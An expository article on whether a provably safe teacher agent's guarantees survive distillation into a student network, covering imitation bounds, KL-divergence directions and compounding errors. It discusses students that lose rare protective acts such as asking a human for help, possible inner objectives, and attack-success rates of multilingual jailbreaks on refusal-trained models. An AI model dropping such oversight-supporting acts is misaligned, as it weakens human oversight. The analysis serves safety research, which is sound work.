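# Preserving a teacher agent's safety properties when distilling it into a trained network

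## What a teacher agent, a distilled student and a safety guarantee are

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to get a small, cheap model from a large one. In work on AI safety, the teacher is sometimes an agent that comes with a proof, or at least a careful argument, that it will stay within certain limits. Such agents tend to be too slow, large or idealised to run, so the usual plan is to train a neural network to imitate the agent and then deploy the network. The proof is about the teacher, and how much of it still holds for the student depends on exactly what it guarantees and on how far, and in which situations, the student's behaviour differs from the teacher's.

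### What the original costs

Some teachers need too much memory. Dynamic programming works backwards from the outcomes to find the best action for every situation in advance, and stores the results in a table. For the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, this table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) replaced a thinned-out version of it with a 2.4-megabyte network in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*.

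Other teachers take too long to choose an action. A planner, for example, solves an optimisation problem at every step rather than storing a table. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) built a planner for a simulated chemical reactor. It took 0.71 seconds on average per decision, but each simulation step lasted only 0.1 seconds. The network they trained to imitate the planner took 3 milliseconds.

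An idealised Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every hypothesis in a very large class and updates these probabilities after each observation. In the extreme case, Solomonoff induction, the class covers every environment that a computer program could generate, and no computer can do the calculation exactly.

A human teacher can answer a hard question with the help of many AI assistants by splitting it into parts, giving the parts to the assistants and combining their answers. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed using this arrangement to generate training data. Because human labour is the scarce resource, they added a model that predicts the person's decisions, so that the person has less work to do.

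*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists as an open problem the gap between agents with provable guarantees and agents that can be run in practice. AISI wants guarantees for agents that can run on the largest current hardware, but much existing theory covers only stand-ins for them, such as Solomonoff inductors. Distillation is one way to try to close that gap.

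### Policies, trajectories and imitation loss

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The teacher and the student are both policies, however they compute their choices. Running a policy once produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of situations and actions in that run. The horizon, written T, is the number of steps in the run.

These definitions apply broadly. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) defines a "situation" as the entire history up to that point, so no situation has to occur twice. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) applies the same framework to language models, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one).

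Distillation trains the student network to make its imitation loss small. This loss is the average, over some distribution of situations, of ℓ(s, student), which measures how much the student disagrees with the teacher in situation s. In the simplest version, ℓ is 1 if the student picks a different action from the teacher and 0 if it picks the same one, so a loss of 0.001 means 99.9% agreement.

The average depends on which situations it covers. The student's actions change what it sees next, so it can end up in quite different situations from the teacher. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) distinguishes the average over situations the teacher meets from the average over situations the student meets. The teacher's average is easier to compute, but the student's is the one that matters in deployment.

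Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, writes the loss more generally. The designer chooses a set of inputs, a signal to compare (an answer, a probability or a chain of reasoning) and a way to score the difference. Anything outside those choices does not affect the loss, so training does not optimize for it.

### Five kinds of guarantee

"Provably safe" covers promises of very different strength, and they respond differently to a student's errors.

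The strictest safety guarantee is a constraint that holds in every state the agent can reach. For example, the planner of Hertneck and colleagues is guaranteed to keep the reactor's temperature and concentration within 0.2 of their target values (in the model's scaled units), and the coolant flow within its limits, at every step from any starting point in a known set.

A bound on expected cost tolerates violations and puts a price on them. Suppose every step costs something between 0 and 1, and write J for the expected total over a run. The promise is that J stays below some figure. Ross and colleagues cite a theorem that relates the student's J to the teacher's. If the student disagrees with the teacher on a fraction ε of the situations the teacher meets, then

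J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε.

For a run of 20 steps with 99.9% agreement, the extra cost is at most 0.4 out of a possible 20. For a run of 1,000 steps with the same agreement, the extra cost is at most 1,000, which is the maximum for any policy, so the bound is uninformative.

Expected cost is a poor guide to rare disasters. If costs are capped at 1, a one-in-a-million event adds at most a millionth to the total, however terrible it is. Some guarantees therefore bound the probability of the event itself. Cohen and colleagues prove such a bound for a Bayesian imitator that learns from a human demonstrator. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, its probability under the imitator also has an upper bound. The result doesn't require specifying in advance which events are dangerous. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio (2024) works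 towards a bound on the probability that a given action violates a safety specification, which would let a system decline the action when the bound is too high.

The imitator of Cohen and colleagues is an idealised learner, and its guarantee is relative to the human it imitates. A network trained to approximate that imitator would be two steps removed from the human, whose caution the argument depends on.

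An agent that learns as it acts cannot be guaranteed to behave well from the first step, because it starts without knowing its environment. A guarantee can instead limit its regret, which is its total shortfall compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) restates the classical result for prediction. If the learner gave the true environment an initial probability w, the sum of its expected squared prediction errors is at most a constant times log₂(1/w), however many steps it takes. For an initial probability of one in a million, that limit is about 20 times the constant.

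The last kind of claim is about an agent's motives rather than its behaviour. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI aligned with an operator if it "is trying to do what" the operator wants. An aligned assistant can therefore misunderstand an instruction or miss a side effect, and knowing more does not make an assistant more aligned. Christiano concedes that the definition is imprecise, because nobody has settled how to apply a word like "motive" to an AI system. Many people would like a student to inherit this guarantee more than any other, but its meaning is the least agreed.

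### The inference from teacher to student

People who deploy a distilled student in place of a safe teacher are relying, openly or not, on an argument with three premises:

1. The teacher has the property.
2. The student is close to the teacher in some measured sense.
3. The property survives departures of that size.

The reactor is one of the clearest examples. Hertneck and colleagues designed the planner so that its limits hold even if every control input is off by up to 0.0051. They proved this under stated assumptions about the reactor model, which covers premises 1 and 3. For premise 2, they ran the network from 34,980 random starting points and compared it with the planner at every step. In 99.87% of the runs, the gap never exceeded 0.0051. They concluded with 99% confidence that the network respects the limits from at least 99% of starting points drawn in the same way.

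The conclusion is weaker than the planner's guarantee, which covered every starting point in the set. The network's guarantee covers all but a small share of them, and the size of that share is somewhat uncertain. The weakening comes entirely from premise 2, because the test sampled starting points instead of examining all of them.

Premise 2 can be made more precise for small problems. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), the teacher acts in a setting with finitely many states and the student is a readable list of rules, so the disagreement rate ε can be calculated directly, without sampling error. The student's total reward is then at most 2Rε/(1−γ)² below the teacher's, where R is the largest reward in a single step and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. The guarantee still concerns an average, and at γ = 0.99 the bound is 20,000Rε.

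Premise 1 gets less attention than it should. Imitation theory doesn't help establish it, because Foster and colleagues stress that their expert is an arbitrary policy, which need not be any good. Their bounds limit the gap between student and expert, so a faithful copy of a dangerous teacher satisfies them.

Premise 3 causes most of the difficulty, and people can easily assume it without noticing. Wang calls a common form of this the "retention assumption". When the student matches the teacher's score on the main benchmark, readers conclude that it has kept whatever made the teacher reliable. The matching score does not logically support that conclusion. Wang points to tests on distilled models of computer code, in which testers rewrote programs without changing what the programs do. They found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% that accuracy scores had missed.

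For claims about motives, premise 3 may not have a clear meaning, because a student can be close to its teacher in outputs without being close in whatever produces them. Christiano and colleagues expect that the trained model in their scheme will generally not reproduce the step-by-step procedure of the team that taught it. They count this as an advantage, because solving a problem whole can be more efficient than solving it in pieces. This difference in procedure also leaves open the possibility that the student pursues an inner objective, a goal of its own that happens to fit the training data.

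Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address all three premises. Their teacher is an ideal, defined as the probabilities that a perfect Bayesian reasoner would assign after reading a carefully labelled dataset. The student is a network that approximates those probabilities. They state their safety result relative to the ideal and treat premise 1, that the ideal itself recognises the relevant hazards, as a separate question. Their approach to premise 3 is unusual. They sort the possible networks into bands by training loss and argue that dangerous ones are rare within each band, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in the training rewards that coordination. They do not argue that every network close to the ideal is safe.

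The theorem assumes this rarity, which the paper supports with plausibility arguments. The paper also sets aside harm from unintentional, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, but these are the ordinary errors of distillation and are enough to break a guarantee.

### A student that agrees 99.9% of the time

In a simple example, a vehicle is on a road that is blocked with probability 0.001 at each step, whatever the vehicle did before, and is otherwise clear. The vehicle can go or stop, and the constraint is that it must never go when the road is blocked. The teacher goes when the road is clear and stops when it is blocked, so it never breaks the constraint.

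A student that always goes agrees with the teacher on 99.9% of steps, but it breaks the constraint the first time it meets a blocked road. The chance of that happening is 63% within 1,000 steps and above 99% within 5,000. This failure may not show up in training, because a record of 500 teacher steps contains no blocked road about 61% of the time, and on such a record the student's imitation loss is exactly zero.

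A different student stops at every blocked road but also stops needlessly on about one clear step in a thousand. It never breaks the constraint, but it too agrees with the teacher 99.9% of the time, so the agreement rate doesn't distinguish the two students.

The student that always goes can still meet some guarantees. If going on a blocked road has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the student's expected cost over 1,000 steps is 1. Distillation would therefore preserve a guarantee that this expected cost stays below 2, but it does not preserve the guarantee that the agent never goes on a blocked road.

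Li and Teng prove that what happens in this toy example also happens to Bayesian learners. If a network approximates the ideal learner with an excess training loss of η, its total prediction error in an environment with initial probability w can exceed the ideal learner's by an amount proportional to η/w. To prove this, they pick an opening sequence that is very unlikely overall but certain in one environment, and make the network guess at random for a long stretch after it. If the opening has a probability of one in a million and the stretch lasts 1,000 steps, this adds at most 0.001 bits to the training loss, but in the environment that always produces the opening, the network guesses at random for all 1,000 steps.

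The excess error is only of order η when averaged over all environments, weighted by their initial probabilities. This is somewhat reassuring if the deployed system meets environments about as often as training assumed, but not if an adversary or a change of circumstances puts it in the rare environment.

Both results depend on how the errors are averaged. In the road example, it is enough to measure the disagreement in each state separately and take the largest, which is 100% for the student that always goes and about 0.1% for the overcautious one.

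## Which measure of closeness carries which guarantee

Teachers and students often choose actions at random, so comparing them means comparing probabilities. For safety, it makes sense to compare whole trajectories, because a collision or a leaked password either happens during a run or doesn't. P(τ) is the probability that a run follows trajectory τ when the teacher acts, and Q(τ) is its probability when the student acts. A bad event is a set of trajectories, with probability p under the teacher and q under the student. If the teacher is guaranteed to have a tiny p, the limit on q depends heavily on how we measure the closeness of Q to P.

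### Four measures

Total variation is the largest gap between P and Q in the probability of any event. It equals half the sum of |P(τ) − Q(τ)| over all trajectories and lies between 0 and 1.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of a probability ratio. It has two directions, which generally give different numbers:

forward KL = KL(P || Q) = Σ P(τ) log [P(τ) / Q(τ)]

reverse KL = KL(Q || P) = Σ Q(τ) log [Q(τ) / P(τ)]

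KL divergence computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Both directions are 0 when P and Q are identical, and neither has an upper limit. Forward KL is infinite if the teacher sometimes takes a trajectory that the student never takes, and reverse KL is infinite if the student sometimes takes one that the teacher never takes.

Maximum divergence is the largest value of log [Q(τ) / P(τ)] over all trajectories. If it is log 1.5, no trajectory is more than 1.5 times as likely under the student as under the teacher.

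### How likely a bad event can become

Suppose that the teacher causes the bad event with probability one in a million.

By the definition of total variation, the student's probability q is at most the teacher's probability p plus the total variation. A total variation of 0.1 therefore allows q to be just over 10% even if p is tiny.

If the maximum divergence is D, every trajectory in the bad event is at most e^D times as likely under the student as under the teacher. Summing over those trajectories gives q ≤ e^D × p, where p and q are the probabilities of the bad event under the teacher and the student. If p is one in a million and D is log 1.5, q is at most 1.5 in a million.

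The KL limits take one more step. Sort all trajectories into two groups, bad and not bad, and compare only the probabilities of the groups. Merging outcomes in this way can lower a KL divergence but never raise it, so

p log(p/q) + (1−p) log[(1−p)/(1−q)] ≤ forward KL

q log(q/p) + (1−q) log[(1−q)/(1−p)] ≤ reverse KL

and the limit is the largest q that satisfies the inequality. In the forward case, the first term almost vanishes when p is tiny, which leaves roughly −log(1−q) ≤ 0.1 for a forward KL of 0.1 nats. The student's probability can then be as high as 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. A teacher that never causes the event at all gives the same figure.

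Reverse KL includes the term q log(q/p), which becomes large when p is small and q is sizeable. Solving the inequality numerically for a reverse KL of 0.1 gives an upper limit on q of about 1.2%.

| Measure and its value | Limit on q when p is one in a million | Limit on q when p is zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation, 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| Forward KL, 0.1 nats | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Reverse KL, 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0 |
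| Maximum divergence, log 1.5 | 1.5 in a million | 0 |

The reverse KL limit falls to zero as p does, but slowly. It is at most (reverse KL + log 2) / log(1/p), and log(1/p) grows slowly as p shrinks. If the teacher's probability drops from one in a million to one in a trillion, the student's limit only drops from 1.2% to 0.47%.

The limits in the table are tight. For a teacher with p of one in a million, a student reaches each limit if it behaves exactly like the teacher, except that it enters the bad trajectories with total probability q and makes all the others proportionally less likely. Pinsker's inequality, a common shortcut, gives a looser limit. It converts a KL of 0.1 in either direction into a total variation of at most 0.22, which hides the difference between the directions.

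Guaranteeing that the student's probability is at most two in a million requires a forward KL below about 0.0000003 nats over the whole run, or a reverse KL below about 0.0000004 nats. Confirming either bound from sampled runs would require an estimate accurate to less than a millionth of a nat. Cohen and colleagues also state a theorem in terms of KL divergence, for an imitator that defers to its demonstrator when unsure.

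Maximum divergence gives by far the best guarantee, but sampling cannot establish a bound on it, because it is a maximum over all trajectories and the worst one may never turn up in a test. It also adds up over steps. Spread evenly over a run of 1,000 steps, a total limit of log 1.5 leaves about 0.0004 per step, so the student can never make an action more than about 0.04% likelier, in relative terms, than the teacher does. A designer would usually have to build this limit into the student rather than rely on training to produce it.

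### Losing a rare protective act

Suppose the teacher asks a human for help in 1% of runs and the student never asks, but is otherwise the same. Every trajectory without a request becomes 1/0.99 times as likely. The reverse KL and the maximum divergence are both log(1/0.99), about 0.01 nats, and the total variation is exactly 0.01. By all three measures, the student is very close to the teacher. But the forward KL is infinite, because the teacher sometimes asks and the student's probability of asking is zero.

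A finite forward KL therefore rules out a student that never asks, but the student may still ask very rarely. If the teacher asks in 1% of runs, a forward KL of 0.1 allows the student's rate to fall to about one run in six million. With 0.01 the rate must stay above 0.16%, and with 0.001 above 0.62%. For the guarantee to be useful, the divergence has to be well below the probability of the act being protected.

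At that point the two directions of KL give nearly the same guarantee, since a reverse KL of 0.001 also keeps the rate of asking above 0.59%. The guarantees differ when the divergence is large compared with the probability of the event, as it almost always is for a one-in-a-million disaster.

The example assumes that the teacher asks at random, in situations where it might also have carried on. Suppose instead that the teacher always asks in one kind of situation, which comes up in 1% of runs. A student that carries on in that situation does something the teacher never does there, so the reverse KL is infinite too.

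Reverse KL and maximum divergence suit guarantees of the form "never do what the teacher never does". If the teacher's probability of an event is exactly zero and either measure is finite, the student's probability is also zero. Forward KL suits safety arguments that rely on something the teacher does occasionally, such as asking, checking or refusing. An argument that relies on both needs both directions of KL, or upper and lower bounds on the probability ratio. For example, if the teacher asks in 1% of runs and causes a disaster in one run per million, a student whose probability for every trajectory is within a factor of 1.5 of the teacher's asks in at least 0.67% of runs and causes the disaster in at most 1.5 runs per million.

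The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a popular compromise. It is the average of the KL divergences of P and Q from their equal mixture. It is at most log 2, about 0.69 nats, so it cannot become infinite and gives neither protection outright. At a value of 0.1, the one-in-a-million event can still have a probability of about 26%, and the student that never asks for help has a divergence of only 0.0035.

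None of these measures accounts for which departures are harmful. In the road example, suppose that the overcautious vehicle stops at random on one clear step in a thousand. Its forward KL over 1,000 steps is about 1 nat. Its reverse KL is infinite because the teacher never stops on a clear road, even though the vehicle is safe. The student that always goes has infinite divergence in both directions, so forward KL distinguishes the two vehicles, whereas the agreement rate could not.

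### The source of the data

Nobody can sum over all trajectories, so in practice training compares the policies one step at a time. The chain rule for KL divergence connects the two. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The environment responds to a given action in the same way whoever took it, so its share cancels in the ratio P(τ)/Q(τ), and the logarithm turns what remains into a sum over steps. Averaging that sum gives

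forward KL = average over the teacher's trajectories of Σ KL(teacher || student) at each step

reverse KL = average over the student's trajectories of Σ KL(student || teacher) at each step

In each case the trajectories come from the policy that is the first argument of the divergence. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, give the proof for language models and point out that choosing a divergence over whole sequences also determines where the data must come from. Behaviour cloning, which fits the student to records of the teacher, lowers the forward KL. On-policy distillation, in which the teacher grades what the student produced, lowers the reverse KL if the grading at each step also uses the reverse KL.

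An engineer can also mix the choices, for example by computing KL(teacher || student) at each step of the student's own trajectories, as several of the safety methods below do. The sum over steps isn't a KL divergence between P and Q, so the event limits derived above don't apply to it. When a run has only one step, the mixed loss is the forward KL, with its limit of 9.5%. For longer runs, adding up the total variation at each step gives a limit of p plus an amount that grows with the length of the run.

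Zucchet and Linderman explain that most on-policy methods treat the student's text as fixed and correct each token only for the mismatch at that token, ignoring how it affects what comes later. The loss still equals the reverse KL of the whole sequence, so a measured value supports the limit on bad events. But the student isn't directly trained to avoid situations it will handle badly.

The other shortcut is to leave out unlikely tokens. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) computes forward KL over only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, to save memory and to avoid training the student on the teacher's improbable choices. Forward KL protects rare actions only when the sum includes them, so if the token that begins a request for help ranks seventeenth, the student can stop producing it without raising this part of the loss.

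### Students that cannot copy everything

A student network is often too small to reproduce all of its teacher's behaviour. The direction of the KL divergence then influences which part it omits.

Suppose a teacher steers round an obstacle, passing it on the left half the time and on the right otherwise. Its steering values cluster around −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and anything between −0.5 and 0.5 hits the obstacle. The student can only produce a single bell curve. The curve with the lowest forward KL has the same mean and variance as the teacher's steering, so it centres on 0, straight ahead, with a standard deviation of about 1. This student hits the obstacle 38% of the time, while the teacher hits it less than once in a million runs.

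The bell curve with the lowest reverse KL sits almost exactly on one of the two clusters. A student that samples from it hits the obstacle about as rarely as the teacher does, but passes it on only one side.

Clusters of likely actions in the teacher's distribution are called modes. Forward KL is "mode-covering" because it heavily penalises the student for leaving out anything the teacher does, so a student with limited capacity also covers the gaps between modes. *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as seeking the mean. Reverse KL is "mode-seeking" because it penalises the student for straying outside the teacher's modes but only lightly for ignoring some of them. Ignoring one way round an obstacle does no harm, but it would matter if the ignored mode were asking for help.

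If the student has enough capacity, both directions of KL divergence have the same optimum, an exact copy of the teacher. Zucchet and Linderman show that close to a perfect match, both also change the student in the same way, to a first approximation. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) argues that the conditions for this equivalence, enough capacity and exact optimisation, rarely hold when the teacher is a much larger language model. The student may also start far from the teacher.

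Zucchet and Linderman also derive an exact statement about entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. It applies to any student whose last layer is of the standard kind in language models, once training on forward KL has settled:

student's average entropy = teacher's average entropy + remaining forward KL

What the student fails to learn appears as extra randomness. Supervised training on text is a special case, in which the implicit teacher is the source of the text and the student's entropy should equal its training loss. This equality held closely for the OLMo 2 and Pythia open model families, on the data each model was last trained on. Zucchet and Linderman conclude that pretrained models tend to assign too much probability to text outside the data distribution, rather than being overconfident about likely text. This is a problem when distilling a safe teacher,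 because some of that excess probability can go to actions the teacher avoids.

Reverse KL has no such identity. In their small simulations, it usually made the student less random than the teacher, but it made the student more random than the teacher when the student had too many situations to learn or the teacher was too random. They did not see this reversal, on average, in their experiments with large language models.

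To separate the effect of the divergence from that of the data, they distilled Qwen3 models of three sizes into a 0.6-billion-parameter student on mathematics problems. They tested forward and reverse KL, each on the teacher's text and on the student's. In every combination, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it. Training on the student's own text raised entropy slightly, an effect one-third to one-half the size of the divergence's. Each setting had only one training run, but the ordering was the same for all three teachers. On-policy distillation's reputation for narrowing a model's behaviour therefore comes mainly from the reverse KL usually used with it.

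Jin and colleagues measured how much reverse KL can narrow a student's distribution. They used it to distill Qwen3-8B into a 1.7-billion-parameter student. On competition mathematics, the teacher's entropy was at least 1 nat at 18.5% of tokens, and the student's at only 6.8%. To counter the narrowing, they added forward KL at tokens where the teacher's entropy was high, which improved the students' results in mathematics.

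That addition covers only part of the safety problem. A teacher that asks for help 1% of the time and otherwise carries on has an entropy of 0.06 nats, below the threshold of 0.8 that Jin and colleagues use. Their method would therefore apply reverse KL alone, as it does when the teacher is confident.

Li and colleagues' method goes further in the same direction. It splits reverse KL into a term for fitting the teacher and a term for the student's own entropy, and gives the fitting term more weight where the teacher is confident. The ideal student then raises each of the teacher's probabilities to a power α and rescales them to sum to 1. With α = 2, a one-in-a-million action becomes one in a trillion, but a 1% request for help also shrinks to 0.01%. Under their weighting rule, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, α for this teacher would be about 190, and the student would almost never ask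 for help. They designed the method to improve general quality, and it did well at that, but rare tokens in that setting are usually noise.

### Comparisons in safety training

In 2026 several groups used these divergences in self-distillation to train language models to refuse harmful requests. The teacher is a copy of the student with extra text in its prompt that makes it behave more safely, and the student learns to behave the same way without that text. *SafeSteer* (2026) gives the usual argument for reverse KL in this setting, that mode-seeking drives the student towards a single, explicit refusal.

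*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses models that refuse harmful requests in English but often comply in other languages. The student receives a request in a language such as Bengali. The teacher also receives the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Training used requests in four languages and the student's own answers. The table gives the average attack success rate across ten languages, in percent.

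| Model and test set | Before training | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3-8B, MultiJail | 21.68 | 12.79 | 10.85 | 10.04 |
| Qwen-3-8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 22.08 | 9.53 | 8.02 | 7.62 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, MultiJail | 21.21 | 2.67 | 2.38 | 2.03 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, PKU-SafeRLHF | 15.82 | 3.84 | 2.62 | 1.78 |

Reverse KL was best in all four comparisons and forward KL was worst. But the rate counts invalid (unintelligible) answers as successful attacks, which distorts the Qwen results. After training with reverse KL, Qwen-3-8B had a rate of 67.62% on the Swahili requests in MultiJail, but only 6.67% of its answers were unsafe and the other 60.95% were invalid. Those invalid Swahili answers account for about 6 of the 10.04 points in the average. The LLaMA model gave few invalid answers, so its results are easier to interpret. On PKU-SafeRLHF,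 which has 500 requests in each language, it failed on about 192 of 5,000 requests after training with forward KL and about 89 after training with reverse KL.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead used an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL, and got a better balance between safety and reasoning than training on fixed examples of safe answers did. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used forward KL.

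Both methods made models safer, so pure reverse KL isn't necessary for that. But the three groups' methods differ in many ways besides the divergence, so comparing their results cannot show which divergence is best. All three groups also trained on the student's own text, so what they call forward KL is the mixed loss described earlier, and none of these experiments tests forward KL over whole trajectories.

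The tests by Qin and colleagues also could not reveal the differences in the worked example, because the failure rates in those tests after training lie between 1% and 13%, while the directions differ most for events that the teacher almost never causes. Even a student with no failures in 5,000 independent trials could have a failure rate of up to about 0.06% (with 95% confidence), which is 600 times one in a million.

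A lower KL value also does not necessarily mean a safer student. Liu and colleagues found that about 8% of tokens accounted for over 80% of the divergence between student and teacher. More than half of the divergence in those tokens came from differences in punctuation, phrasing or confidence that were unrelated to safety. A student could therefore remove about 40% of its KL by copying the teacher's style, without becoming any more likely to refuse.

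Liu and colleagues and *SafeSteer* both respond by restricting the loss to tokens that matter for safety. Liu and colleagues train on about 2% of tokens and report better safety and reasoning than when training on all of them. But the limits on bad events hold only when the divergence covers every token. A small loss on a chosen list of words does not constrain the student's other words, and a harmful answer can consist entirely of those.

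## Training on the teacher's own trajectories

Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to distill a teacher, records the teacher's runs and trains the student to predict its action in each recorded situation. It needs no access to the teacher beyond the records, but those records contain only situations that the teacher reached. After its first mistake, the student may be in a situation the teacher never reaches. Training has not taught it what to do there, so further mistakes become more likely.

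### How one mistake becomes many

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that these compounding errors can make the student's extra cost grow with the square of the horizon. Their theorem gives the T²ε bound stated earlier, where ε is the student's error rate in situations the teacher encounters and each step costs between 0 and 1.

The proof is short if the teacher is deterministic. Until its first mistake, the student acts as the teacher would, so it meets only situations that the teacher also meets. The probability that it makes a mistake during the run is therefore at most Tε. In the worst case, the student's cost is 1 higher than the teacher's at every step after the first mistake. The expected extra cost per step is then at most Tε, which adds up to at most T²ε over T steps.

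*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a finer count of errors for a student that errs with probability ε at each step and never recovers. For 1,000 steps and 99.9% agreement, the count is about 368, so the bound of 1,000 is too high in this case, by less than a factor of three.

Ross and colleagues cite a milder example by Kääriäinen, in which a student predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. During training, the previous item is always correct. In use, it is the student's own last prediction. If the error rate in training is ε, the expected number of mistakes over T items is

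T/2 − [1 − (1−2ε)^(T+1)] / (4ε) + 1/2.

For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is about 29. With correct inputs, the same student would make one mistake in 100 items.

The formula fits a sequence of two symbols in which each symbol determines the next. A single slip puts the student on the wrong symbol, and every later prediction is wrong until a second slip switches it back. The probability of being wrong at step t is (1 − (1−2ε)^t)/2, and summing over the steps gives the formula.

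These calculations assume a student with a given error rate, but training might never produce such a student. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example, cloning a single recorded run copies the teacher perfectly. They therefore looked for environments where every learner does badly. With S possible situations, N recorded runs and a policy that may differ from step to step, any learner can lose an amount of order S·T²/N, even if it can consult the teacher while it acts. The learner loses because it has to guess in situations that never occurred in the data.

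### When the horizon stops mattering

Foster and colleagues proved a much better bound for behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models. If the student gave probability q to the action that the teacher took, the loss for that step is log(1/q). For a deterministic teacher, with probability at least 1−δ over the choice of training runs,

J(student) − J(teacher) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

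Here n is the number of recorded runs, |Π| is the number of policies the student could end up with, and R is the range of the total cost of a run. The horizon T does not appear explicitly in the bound. If each step can have a cost of up to 1, then R = T and the bound grows linearly with T instead of quadratically.

The proof measures disagreement per run instead of per step, using the probability that student and teacher choose differently at least once in a run. This probability is the same whichever of them is acting, because both follow the same path until they first disagree. Data from the teacher's runs can therefore bound this probability for the student's runs too.

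The result depends on three conditions:

- **Realizability.** Some available policy matches the teacher exactly. If another policy disagrees with the teacher in 1% of runs, a few hundred runs will usually expose it, however long each run is.
- **A shared policy.** The student uses the same parameters at every step, so |Π| need not grow with the horizon. With a separate policy for each step, log|Π| is proportional to T and the quadratic growth returns, as in the result of Rajaraman and colleagues.
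- **Logarithmic loss.** For deterministic policies and a perfect fit, simply counting disagreements works equally well. The logarithmic loss also handles random teachers and imperfect training. Any excess loss per run adds to the bound in proportion to R, although a fixed excess per step still accumulates over a longer run.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with students that had the same architecture as their teachers, to ensure realizability. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, a simulated walking task, and in the Atari game Beamrider, and scaled the rewards to keep the teacher's total the same. The student's shortfall did not grow significantly with the horizon, and in Beamrider it shrank, perhaps because longer runs contain more data.

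The shortfall grew slightly in a driving game with obstacles, and more clearly when a small transformer had to close sequences of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute the bracket result to the task itself, because longer sequences needed a more complex teacher, as measured by the size of its weights, and so a larger set of possible students. That is consistent with the theorem, but a longer horizon can still make a language task harder to distill.

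### Continuous actions

The improved bound relies on the student matching the teacher's actions exactly in most runs, which is reasonable when the actions are words or moves in a game. But if the action is a steering angle, a student that outputs 0.3001 instead of 0.3 has already disagreed. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can estimate a smooth function to within about 1/n from n exact samples and still have a disagreement rate of 100%. Such students need small differences in action to stay small.

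Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the student's errors may not stay small even if the system is stable both by itself and under the teacher's control. In a stable system, the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially.

The proof uses two systems that produce identical teacher data. The state has two coordinates, x and y. In the relevant runs, x starts at zero and stays there, so the data show how the teacher responds to y but not to x. When x is small, a smooth student adds roughly a·x to its response, for some number a. If it has copied the teacher's response to y, each step multiplies x by a + 1.25 in the first system and by a − 0.94 in the second. These multipliers differ by 2.19, so they cannot both lie between −1 and 1. Whatever the value of a, x grows exponentially in at least one system.

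Copying the teacher causes the instability. In the first system, x stays bounded without any control because it is coupled to y. The teacher's response to y cancels that coupling, which is safe for the teacher because the teacher also corrects x directly. The student learns to cancel the coupling but has no data on the correction.

The last requirement is a small initial error. Some runs start in a separate region where the teacher's action is a complicated function of the state. The student gets this action slightly wrong and arrives at a small nonzero x, while the teacher arrives at exactly x = 0.

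If training can reduce the student's error on the teacher's states to ε, the student's error in deployment over T steps is at least proportional to 1.05^T × ε, up to a ceiling set by the student's smoothness. The factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The teacher incurs a penalty of exactly zero in these problems, and the student's large errors occur with a fixed probability, not just in rare runs. The result applies to any algorithm that learns only from the records, provided that the student is smooth, reacts only to the current state and has no randomness beyond noise that is the same in every state. If the system may be unstable without the teacher, the factor becomes 2^T for every kind of student.

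This growth is a worst case, and Foster and colleagues did not see it in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. The proof assumes that the learner does not know which system it is in. A designer who knows the dynamics could consider only students that keep the system stable, although finding one may take a lot of computation. This is often possible when the teacher is a planner, because planners such as the one for the chemical reactor already contain a model of the system.

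Simchowitz and colleagues also identify several ways round the stable-system result:

- **Action chunks.** The student commits to several actions at a time without looking at the state in between. The system's own stability then damps errors within each chunk.
- **Memory.** A student that remembers what happened after its last action can work out which system it is in.
- **Randomness that depends on the state.** Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, can represent this.
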